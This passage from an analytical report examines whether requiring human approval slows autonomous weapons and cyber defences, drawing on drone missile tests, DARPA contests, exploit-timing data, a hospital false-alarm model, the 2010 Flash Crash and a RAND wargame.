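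The accounts also disagree about the pilot's role. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that Centaur issued "fire commands", with a safety pilot on board who could take over. Unlike a cue, a command might not leave the decision to the pilot. If Felstead is right that Centaur cued the pilot, the Gripen already had a human checkpoint, with no radio link for an enemy to jam. A log of how long the pilot took to respond to each cue would be direct evidence of the delay that approval adds.

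A safety pilot who is there only to prevent a crash cannot replace that checkpoint, because the pilot can do the job well without knowing anything about the target.

### The simulated robot units

The claim that human control makes a force lose comes most directly from System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a programme of DARPA and the US Army. According to DARPA's *SESU*, the programme aims to help a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers disrupt a much larger and better-armed enemy. In the simulations, soldiers commanded such a unit alongside software-controlled swarms of drones and ground robots.

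The original report, Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020), bases its account of SESU on one panellist at an Army conference, which the reporter could attend only on condition of not naming him. The panellist said that "the humans constantly want to interrupt" the swarms. He said that sending a person a picture of the target and waiting for them to look at it and press the button took "an eternity at machine speed". "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose," he said.

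That last remark is a prediction, but Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* presents it as a result, reporting that interventions slowed the unit enough to make it lose against companies with less human involvement. Breaking Defense reports no such defeat. Smithsonian gives no source for the claim, which may have come from the *New Scientist* coverage it also drew on.

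As far as the reports show, only the amount of interference by soldiers with the software varied. The reports do not give the number of battles or interventions, the delay each intervention caused, or a win-loss record. They also do not mention whether any intervention prevented a mistake, such as an attack on friendly troops. On this evidence, the unit might have lost anywhere from one battle in a hundred to half of them because of human control.

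Interrupting a swarm also covers much more than approving its shots. A soldier who sends a robot round the other side of a building is micromanaging it, and an army could forbid that while still requiring approval to fire. Breaking Defense describes three drawbacks of human control: it slows the machines down, it depends on a network that always works, and it restricts them to tactics that people can think of. The third comes mainly from micromanagement. Software that learns by trial and error tries many bad ideas and occasionally finds a brilliant one, which it can still use to get into position if a person only approves the shot at the end. That approval still depends on a working network, a problem drone pilots in Ukraine know well.

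The soldiers may also have interrupted so often because the machines were new to them. One panellist recalled that when his team got its first digital calculator in the 1970s, they checked its answers against a slide rule for months. Soldiers who trained with a swarm for a year would probably interrupt it less. That could mean they had learned when to trust it, or that they had stopped checking, as the Patriot crews did.

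Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to how armies might use the study. In comments to *New Scientist* quoted by Smithsonian, he said it pointed to a slippery slope, and that partial human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, gave a precedent. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare when Germany waged it in the First World War, then adopted it against Japan after Pearl Harbor. Neither argument depends on the SESU finding being true. Commanders may remove a checkpoint because they believe it is making them lose the war, and an unpublished simulation can be enough to persuade them.

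### Who approved the missile shots

Three countries have now fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets. The Americans call such jets collaborative combat aircraft because they are meant to fly alongside crewed ones.

| | Kizilelma (Turkey) | MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | YFQ-44A (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 November 2025 | 8 December 2025 | Announced July 2026 |
| Target | Jet-powered drone | Jet-powered drone | Simulated |
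| Source of the target track | Its own radar | A crewed F/A-18F fighter | Not disclosed |
| Who authorised the shot | Not disclosed | An operator on an E-7A radar aircraft | A human operator, beyond line of sight |

Australia has given the clearest account. According to Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, an operator on the E-7A took charge of the drone once it was airborne. A fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data with the E-7A and the MQ-28. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, Australia's air force chief, described the same sequence in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). According to the headline of FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*, the human input was four commands.

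The operator therefore had very few tasks, one of which was to authorise the attack. It is less clear how much the drone could have done without the fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* notes that neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the drone could have found and tracked the target alone.

Baykar, the manufacturer, says in *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) that the Kizilelma found its target with its own radar, but does not say who gave the order to fire. Turkish Minute (2025) reports the company's claim that the drone used the missile "independently" against a target outside the operator's line of sight. This could mean that nobody approved the shot, or only that the drone did not need another aircraft's radar. Five F-16s flew in formation with the Kizilelma on the day of the test, and The War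 Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* raises the question of how far crewed fighters were controlling it.

In the American shot, the YFQ-44A's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired "as instructed", a manager at Anduril, which makes the aircraft, told Breaking Defense (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). The Air Force expected a similar test of its other new combat drone, the YFQ-42A, in the autumn.

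The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator". In it, General Dale White says the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements are true if the pilot approves one target and the software chooses when and from where to fire. But if the parameters can cover a whole class of targets, the pilot is authorising attacks in advance. The Air Force has not said how wide the parameters can be.

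All three shots took place on test ranges, without an enemy who could shoot first. They show that a person in another aircraft or beyond the horizon can authorise a missile shot, but not how often in a war the authorisation would arrive too late.

### What a ten-second approval costs

The disadvantage of needing human approval depends heavily on distance. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 300 metres per second each, closing the gap by 600 metres every second. Both carry missiles that are useful from 60 km. On one side, a person needs 10 seconds to approve a shot and can start deciding as soon as the target appears.

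| Distance when the target appears | Time until missile range | Delay caused by approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 67 s | None |
| 64 km | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 60 km | None | 10 s |

At 100 km, approval doesn't delay the shot, because the person finishes long before the aircraft is close enough to fire usefully. At 60 km, an enemy without a checkpoint fires at once. If both sides' missiles average 1,000 metres per second and neither aircraft turns, the enemy's missile hits after 46 seconds. The side waiting for approval fires 10 seconds later, and its missile arrives about 5 seconds after the enemy's. That missile may still destroy the enemy, but the side that fired it has probably already lost its own aircraft. The enemy can also turn away during those 10 seconds, before anyone has fired back.

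Early detection therefore matters more than a fast operator, as it did for ships. Stealth and jamming can move a fight from the top row to the bottom row.

Adding drones can also leave a pilot too little time to approve every shot. In the 67 seconds of the top row, one person can make six ten-second decisions. Australia wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed one. If each of three drones has two targets, the pilot can approve all six shots in time only by doing nothing else. With a fourth drone, two shots would be late. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that as one commander directs more aircraft at a faster pace, people may come to see the human as a "temporal bottleneck".

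Approving each shot in a dogfight is hopeless. A fighter that turns at 20 degrees per second turns 200 degrees in 10 seconds, so a target that was in front of it may then be behind it. Even a half-second delay puts the aim off by 10 degrees. But the pilot could approve the opponent as a target once, before the two aircraft meet, and leave the flying and shooting to the software. This resembles terminal guidance on a small drone and carries the same risk that the software loses the approved target and attacks another.

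The AlphaDogfight result is therefore strong evidence against having a human fly the aircraft in close combat, but weak evidence against having a human choose the target.

### How to test the checkpoint fairly

A fair trial would keep the machines, the missions and the enemy the same and change only the human role. It would need at least five arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it would measure |
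|---|---|
| The software fires freely | The baseline |
| A person must approve each shot | The effect of a human in the loop |
| A person can veto each shot | The effect of a human on the loop |
| A person approves targets or limits before the fight | The effect of advance authorisation |
| The software waits as long as a person would, then fires anyway | The cost of delay alone |

The last arrangement, an empty pause, would be useless in war, but in a test it would help show why a unit loses. If the unit loses as often with the pause as with a person, the delay is hurting it, and better sensors or more operators might fix that. If it does worse with a person, people are rejecting shots they should have approved, and they need better training or displays.

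The battles must also contain things the software should not attack, such as airliners, friendly aircraft with broken transponders and decoys. If everything in the simulation is a valid target, a checkpoint has no wrong attacks to prevent and can only add delay. AlphaDogfight had this flaw by design, and the SESU reports do not mention anything the software should not have attacked. The scoring would have to count mistaken attacks alongside victories and losses.

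Operators in a trial should see only what they would know in a real battle. The Army had software for this before the SESU reports appeared. Breaking Defense (2019) described a wargame on OneSAF, an Army combat model that limits each player to what their simulated soldiers could know. The software under test should face the same limits, which the AlphaDogfight agent did not. Operators also need proper training first, or the trial will mostly measure how people react to an unfamiliar machine.

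The enemy team should know which arrangement it faces and have time to exploit it. A fixed script would hide each arrangement's weaknesses and could favour either side.

Such a trial needs far more than five fights. If units win 60% of battles when they fire freely and 50% when a human must approve each attack, testers need roughly 390 battles under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the rate of mistaken attacks takes more battles because they are rarer. If 300 battles passed without one, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. This many live flights would be too expensive, so most of the testing has to happen in simulation, with enough real flights to check that the simulated sensors and links fail as often as real ones do.

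The Army has the computing power for it. One of its researchers told the 2020 conference that his team had already run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights. Human operators are harder to supply because they can't run battles thousands of times faster than real time. Three arrangements have a person acting during the fight or just before it. Running 390 battles of 20 minutes under each would take 390 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one crew. That would cost far less than a single combat drone, and spreading the battles over several crews would also avoid relying on one pilot, as AlphaDogfight did.

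## Cyber attack and defence without a human in each step

In air combat, the ten seconds a person needs to approve a shot are one delay among several, because aircraft and missiles take time to cover distance. Software attacks have almost no such delays. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds, and a defending program can block an attack without launching anything. The sensing, link and action times in the survival condition are therefore close to zero, and the human decision takes up nearly all of the total.

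Overloading the defender is also much cheaper with cyber attacks than with missiles. A force has to build every missile it fires, whereas anyone with a program that breaks into one computer can copy it and try it on a million others. Producing the first copy used to require scarce experts. The Cipher Brief essay cites Sean Heelan's view that a capable state is now limited by how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) it can consume, rather than by how many skilled hackers it can recruit.

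But a cyber campaign also has slow parts. An attacker must first find a software flaw and write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. The defender must find the flaw too, and write a patch to repair it. People used to do all of this by hand, over days or months. DARPA held two contests, with finals nine years apart, to see how much of it machines could do alone.

### Machines against machines in 2016

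More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Brumley (2018) explains the rules in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. His company, ForAllSecure, built the winning machine, Mayhem.

1. DARPA's referee system sent every machine the same programs, which contained flaws and which nobody had analysed before.
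2. A machine scored for attack if its exploit worked against the copies its rivals were running.
3. It defended itself by submitting a patched copy. The referee checked whether the patch was secure, whether the program still did everything it used to do, and how much the patch slowed it down.
4. The rivals then received the patch, and could copy it or look for a way round it.

The third rule penalised hasty repairs. If a patch increased a program's use of computing resources by more than 5%, Mayhem might do better to leave the flaw in place unless it estimated that someone was attacking.

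Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, records 96 rounds in 9 hours and 12 minutes, or just under six minutes per round. The teams had set up their machines the night before, and DARPA then cut off all access. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, Brumley recalls that Mayhem stopped submitting anything after round 40. The team asked for a reboot, which a technician might have completed within one round, but the organisers refused. Mayhem won because its early lead was so large, but by this account it was out of action for 56 rounds, more than five hours.

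The organisers of DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, which pits expert hacking teams against one another, then invited Mayhem to play against people for about 48 hours. DARPA (2016) reported that Mike Walker, who ran the DARPA programme, said any result except last place would be "shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368 and the winner had 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

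In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, members of Mayhem's team blame its loss to human teams on technical problems and the choice of tasks. The machine final had around 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while the human contest had about a dozen harder ones. Mayhem could try huge numbers of inputs, and once produced an exploit in a fraction of a second for a line of code that had defeated a top human team. Humans were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack.

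A last-place finish in 2016 is weak evidence of what machines can do in 2026. The Cipher Brief essay cites two claims by Anthropic about its own models. The company reported early this year that Claude had found over 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which had survived decades of expert review. It also described a later model, Mythos, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input.

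### Finding and repairing flaws in 2025

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested only defence. The seven finalists' systems did not attack one another but searched real open-source software, into which the organisers had inserted flaws, and tried to repair what they found. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

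Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each success as a task, whether the system proved that a flaw existed, patched it, judged a bug report or linked several of these together. The presentation gives total spending of $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws repaired. This overstates the cost for any single system, because the seven teams often repaired the same flaw, but a buyer should not expect to get a repair for $152.

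Breakdowns affected the results more than skill did. Zhang and colleagues found that the winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up mainly because its system kept running. Its two closest rivals stopped producing output, one after the third of seven phases and the other after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw, used up its resources and crashed. Ordinary techniques, applied reliably, would have been enough for a top-three place. As in 2016, the worst losses came from stoppages that an operator could have noticed.

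The scoring also favoured speed over caution. A team that submitted a patch at the last minute lost half the points for it, while a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score on a challenge. That is reasonable for research, but a hospital would weigh a bad patch very differently. Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers manually check the patches that two other AI agents wrote for the same flaws, since a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. The agents' AI use cost about $341, and the manual check took two person-weeks.

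### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

The case for skipping that review relies largely on the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. The Cipher Brief essay uses it to argue that having a person review each patch can ensure that the defender loses. The essay repeats the site's projection that the average time will fall to one hour this year and one minute by 2028.

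Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US national database to the earliest sign of real exploitation in either of two catalogues, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the company VulnCheck. The mean excludes the top and bottom 5% of values.

| Year of flaw | Exploited flaws | Median | Trimmed mean | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
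|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 830 days | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 days | 304 days | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 127 days | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 21 days | 54% |
| 2026 (to May) | 44 | 0 days | 2.4 days | 68% |

These figures cover only the roughly 1.5% of published flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. They also make exploitation in recent years look faster than it was, because a flaw disclosed this spring cannot yet have a two-year delay.

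Suppose attackers never got any faster. Of every 100 flaws from a given year that they eventually exploit, they exploit 20 by the day of disclosure and 10 more in each of the next eight years. After eight years, the median delay is about three years. But after only one year, the catalogues list just 30 of the 100, 20 of which were exploited by the day of disclosure. The median is therefore zero and the last column shows 67%, even though attackers are no faster.

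This cannot explain the whole trend. The Clock lists more flaws for 2025 than for 2018, whereas the newer year in the example has far fewer. The number exploited by the day of disclosure also rose, from about 52 to about 261. But record-keeping improved too. CISA's catalogue only began in November 2021, and the Clock uses the date CISA added a flaw. If CISA were the only source, a flaw that attackers exploited at once in mid-2018 would show a delay of more than 1,200 days. The Clock reduces this error by using the dates of published exploit code for older flaws, but this introduces another error because code can be public before anyone attacks with it.

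Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects to the starting date too. The database often publishes a flaw some time after its first public disclosure, so the Clock counts an attack between the two dates as coming before disclosure when it came after. For 2024 the Clock listed 320 flaws exploited before defenders had any warning, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, had 89. The objection is sound, although Jericho has a competing product to defend. The site has also changed its method. An earlier description by Zero Day Clock included the dates of demonstration code on GitHub, with a warning that such code is not the same as a working weapon.

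Google's separate estimate also shows a decline, but the Clock's mean for 2018 is 13 times as long as Google's. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's averages as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. The negative numbers mean that exploitation began, on average, before a patch existed. Removing the human reviewer gains nothing in those cases, because there is no patch to review yet.

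Human review could matter for flaws that attackers exploit after a patch comes out. StackHawk (2026), a security company, cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A one-hour review would fit easily into the time available for most of these flaws. Organisations lose far more time elsewhere. An American health research official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A full day of human checking would be 0.2% of those 491 days.

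Defenders have the least time to act once attackers have broken in. Help Net Security reports that attackers take 22 seconds to pass access to a victim's network on to others. A person could make two ten-second decisions in that time, but only if they were already watching the screen when the alarm sounded.

### Which steps a machine may take alone

The Cipher Brief essay argues against any blanket rule requiring a human in the loop, because such a rule treats very different actions alike. It proposes rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences. Network defenders could apply these distinctions.

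| Action | How to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office computer | Reconnect it | Machine |
| Block traffic from one outside address | Remove the block | Machine, with a time limit |
| Install a patch | Restore the old version | Machine after tests, or a person |
| Erase a computer | Impossible without a backup | Person |
| Interfere with a computer on someone else's network | Often impossible | Person |

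Outward actions belong with people partly because the owner of the other computer may be a bystander. They are also usually less urgent. Isolating a computer can stop an attack from spreading in the next second, but once the defender has done that, striking back can normally wait for someone to establish who was responsible. (The American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human judgement over the use of force, excludes cyber capabilities.)

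Some companies already have a person check an AI system's work before it leaves the company. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) discusses XBOW, an AI system that its makers advertised as needing "no human input" and that topped a leaderboard for finding flaws in other companies' software. XBOW generated 1,060 findings by itself, but its makers' security staff reviewed them before sending any to the platform, as the platform's policy on automated tools required. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that XBOW was only semi-autonomous. But the review was sensible, because a false report wastes another company's time and XBOW lost little by waiting.

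### A hospital cut off by a false alarm

A hospital is a good test of isolation, which looks like the safest item in the table. A hypothetical hospital with 5,000 connected devices, whose software wrongly flags a device once in every 10,000 device-days, would have about 180 false alarms a year. If the software also flagged two real intrusions that year, only about one alarm in 91 would be real.

The attack doubles the number of infected devices every minute, so it reaches all 5,000 in just over 12 minutes. The technician on call needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, which is too long. If the attack succeeds, the hospital loses its network for two weeks, or 336 hours. Suppose that isolating the first device stops 95% of attacks, and that cutting off the whole network stops them all.

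| Automatic response | Average loss of the whole network per alarm |
|---|---|
| None until the technician has checked | 336 ÷ 91 = 3.7 hours |
| Cut off the whole network for 15 minutes | 0.25 hours |
| Isolate one device for 15 minutes | 5% of 336 ÷ 91 = 0.18 hours |

Waiting for a person is by far the worst choice here, even though 90 of every 91 alarms are false. Isolating one device is slightly better than taking the whole hospital offline at every alarm, which loses about 45 hours a year. If isolating one device stopped fewer than about 93% of attacks, taking the whole hospital offline would lose fewer hours.

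The length of an outage is a poor measure of harm in a hospital. A technician can reconnect the network in a minute, but cannot undo harm to a patient whose monitor failed to alert a nurse while it was down. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what happens while it is in effect. A laptop can stay isolated until morning, but isolating a heart monitor may cause permanent harm within minutes.

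The hospital could let the software isolate office computers at once, but require a person's approval for clinical equipment and the main network. An attack that starts on a heart monitor can then spread while staff decide. Engineers can reduce this risk by putting monitors on a separate network with few connections to the rest, so that the software can close those connections while the monitors keep sending data to the nurses' station. Like checking an Aegis doctrine statement, this work should be done in the months before an attack.

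### An enemy who sets off the alarm on purpose

The calculation assumes that false alarms arrive at random, but an enemy who learns what triggers the response can cause them at will without breaking in. If each alarm cuts off the whole network for 15 minutes, 96 well-spaced alarms keep the hospital offline all day. The same alarms would disconnect only one device at a time if the response isolated a single device. Narrow responses therefore limit the harm from deliberate false alarms much better than broad ones do, which is a stronger argument for them than the small difference in the table.

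An enemy can still trigger many alarms at once and choose the moment, such as the hour after a missile strike, when casualties are arriving. A limit on how many devices the software may isolate on its own would contain the damage, but the enemy can use up the limit with false alarms and then start the real attack. When the software reaches the limit, it should call a person at once and keep isolating only the devices that the hospital can most easily do without.

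Blocking traffic has a similar weakness. If the enemy makes an attack appear to come from the laboratory that processes the hospital's blood tests, an automatic block cuts off the laboratory. The hospital can reduce the harm by making blocks expire after a few minutes and by keeping a list of partners that only a person may block, but both measures weaken its protection somewhat.

Provocation is most dangerous when the automatic response reaches outside the defender's network. If a program struck back at the apparent source of an attack, an enemy could forge evidence to direct the strike at an ally or another hospital. One forgery would be enough, and apologising afterwards would not repair the damage. The slowness of a human check is useful here because it leaves more time to detect the forgery.

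### What carries over to physical weapons

Far fewer actions are reversible with weapons. A defence can turn a radar or move a ship without hurting anyone, but most of the steps that stop a missile involve firing at it. Even preparing to fire can have irreversible results, as it did in 2003 when an officer had the Patriot launchers readied without meaning to fire and a missile was launched.

Irreversible actions can also be fairly harmless. Destroying an uncrewed drone over empty sea cannot be undone, but a mistake there costs only money, so automatic fire at the drone is easier to justify than an automatic shutdown of a hospital network. For weapons, the likely harm from a mistake is a better dividing line than whether the action can be undone, and it explains why a Phalanx on automatic is acceptable in some waters and dangerous in others.

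Software defenders can also test a patch before they use it. They can install it on a copy of the program, run it and discard the copy if it fails, as Mayhem did before it submitted its patches. An air defence crew cannot try a shot first to find out whether it would hit an airliner, so it can only test its rules beforehand, in simulation or by flying friendly aircraft past the radar.

An enemy can provoke automatic weapons just as it can provoke automatic cyber defences, and this does the defender more harm because interceptors run out. A launcher with eight interceptors is empty after firing at eight decoys, whereas a network can isolate the same computer repeatedly. An enemy that knows an automatic defence will fire at anything approaching below a certain height can send cheap drones first and missiles later. A person who can hold fire may save some of the interceptors, if there is enough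 time to intervene.

A drone's control station is a computer on a network, and software that protects the network may isolate it after an alarm. If the weapon's rules let it continue without a link, a false alarm would cut off the operator just as jamming would, and an enemy could trigger one deliberately. Engineers should therefore put the operator's link on a separate network and exempt it from automatic isolation, as with the heart monitors. If the link still fails, the weapon should hold fire unless someone has authorised it in advance to continue.

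## Fast machines reacting to each other: the 2010 Flash Crash and a RAND wargame

If opposing weapons carry on without their operators and can fire without approval, they could start a fight that neither government chose, or widen a small one before anyone understands it. No war is known to have begun this way, so people who warn of one usually point to the Flash Crash in the American stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

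### The crash and the five-second pause

Share prices had been falling all day. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis. An E-mini is a futures contract, traded electronically in Chicago, that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written by staff of the two American market regulators, traces the crash to this order. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

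High-frequency trading programs, which buy and resell within moments and avoid holding much, bought many of the contracts. They soon held more than they were designed to hold and began to sell, largely to one another. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The seller's program counted all these trades as volume and sold faster. Each program was following its instructions, and together they drove the price down.

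The E-mini lost nearly 5% in about three and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points. At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. The exchange designed the pause to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. These sales can push the price low enough to trigger more stop-loss orders. The E-mini began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 pm it had recovered completely.

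The pause covered only the futures contract, and some shares were still collapsing after it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2.46 pm to one cent at 2.49, then traded at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### Disputes about the cause

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market and put its sales at about 1% of the day's volume. That is roughly right, since its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million counted that day by CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange. But a daily share is a poor measure of the sales' effect during a crash that lasted minutes, when most of the other buyers had gone.

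In 2015 the US government blamed a second seller, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders he did not intend to complete in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later price changes. They concluded that he very probably did not cause the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation fits the data. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but the plea does not show that his spoofing caused the crash.

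The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. The regulators' slides for a joint meeting (SEC and CFTC, 2010) date the rebound to the pause. Aldrich and his two co-authors noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that follows the same index had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they could not trust the data, and returned once they could tell which prices were old. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

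Their comparison with 9 August 2011 suggests that speed alone does not cause a flash crash. The market was under similar stress that day and the exchange handled more messages than ever before, yet there was no flash crash. In their simulation, the danger depends on the number of fast programs relative to slower traders, who buy when a share is cheap for what the company is worth. The slower traders steady the market because their reason for buying does not come from watching the programs. A human checkpoint could steady a weapon in the same way, but only if the person knows something that did not come from the weapon's sensors.

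### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and the author of *Army of None* (2018), made "flash war" the usual name for the military version. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German researchers, developed the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, two enemies place weapons that can fire without approval close to each other.
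2. One weapon malfunctions or mistakes something harmless for an attack, and fires.
3. The other side's weapons correctly detect that someone is shooting at them, and fire back.
4. The first side's weapons now face a real attack and respond to that.
5. By the time either government understands what is happening, people are dead and each side has evidence that the other attacked it.

Only step 2 requires a mistake. From step 3 onwards, every weapon may work as designed, so better target recognition makes the first shot rarer but does not stop the exchange that follows. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the mistake ended there because the British did not shoot back. Trading programs interact with each other every day, but Altmann and Sauer also point out that neither side can test its weapons against the other's beforehand.

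Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side answers. Suppose one side fires *a* shots on average for each shot it receives, and the other fires *b*. After one stray shot:

> shots in the exchange after n round trips = (a × b)ⁿ

If a × b is below 1, the exchange dies out. Above 1, the exchange grows until someone stops it or the weapons run out. The table assumes that both sides answer at the same rate and that each reply takes five seconds.

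| Shots fired per shot received | Shots in the last reply of the first minute | Total shots in that minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 387 |

In the last row, a person who switches off one side's weapons after 30 seconds limits the total to about 32 shots. If that person needs a full minute to realise what is happening, more than 350 further shots are fired first.

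The five-second reply is the most doubtful number here. A missile at 300 metres per second takes five and a half minutes to cover 100 km, so two fleets that far apart would need more than an hour for the same 12 replies, giving people many chances to intervene. Small drones 500 m apart could exchange fire in seconds, and software attacks are faster still. The flash-war argument is therefore much stronger for close or electronic encounters than for most missile exchanges, although a fast exchange between drones could give commanders a reason to launch missiles.

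People can also make the fatal decisions themselves. Wiley (2018), a US submarine commander, and a co-author wrote a fictional account of a US–China flash war that kills millions in under two hours. Neither side has fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorise the last step, a limited nuclear exchange, each believing they are acting in self-defence. The story is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it describes a plausible way for fast technology to rush people who are still formally in charge.

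### Where the comparison with a market fails

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's rules bound everyone who traded E-minis, so when its software paused trading for five seconds, no trader could use the pause against the others. Two enemies have no shared operator that can pause both sides' weapons, so if one side's weapons pause, the other side's can keep firing.

Exchanges could also cancel trades, so an investor who had sold Accenture for a cent could get the shares back. The sinking of a ship can't be reversed, and the deaths become a reason for the next attack. Traders who suffered in the crash had no comparable reason to bring down the market again the next day.

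A clash at sea would also be harder to investigate than the Flash Crash. Aldrich and his co-authors had the exchange's own record of orders but still could not determine what caused the market's recovery, partly because trading firms keep their algorithms secret. After a clash, each government would hold only its own part of the record and would have good reasons to keep it from the other.

These differences would make a flash war worse than a flash crash, but they do not make one more likely. Armed forces fire far less often than trading programs trade, and they have limited ammunition. A commander who is unsure can also leave weapons switched off, whereas a trading firm earns nothing while its programs are idle.

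### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore what happens when both sides have armed machines (*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, 2020). Players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where China dominated the region, the other three tried to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems.

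The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, recounts the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was old-fashioned enough that this made little difference.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
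3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
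6. China fired missiles at the fleets around the islands and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

In the wargame, China let machines make many of its decisions but had crews aboard its ships and submarines. Japan and the United States mostly kept the decisions with people and sent machines to the front. RAND's researchers considered China's combination more dangerous, because it produces decisions nobody expects and puts people where the enemy's reply will kill them. But the side with human decision-makers was more passive, and China largely decided when the conflict would escalate.

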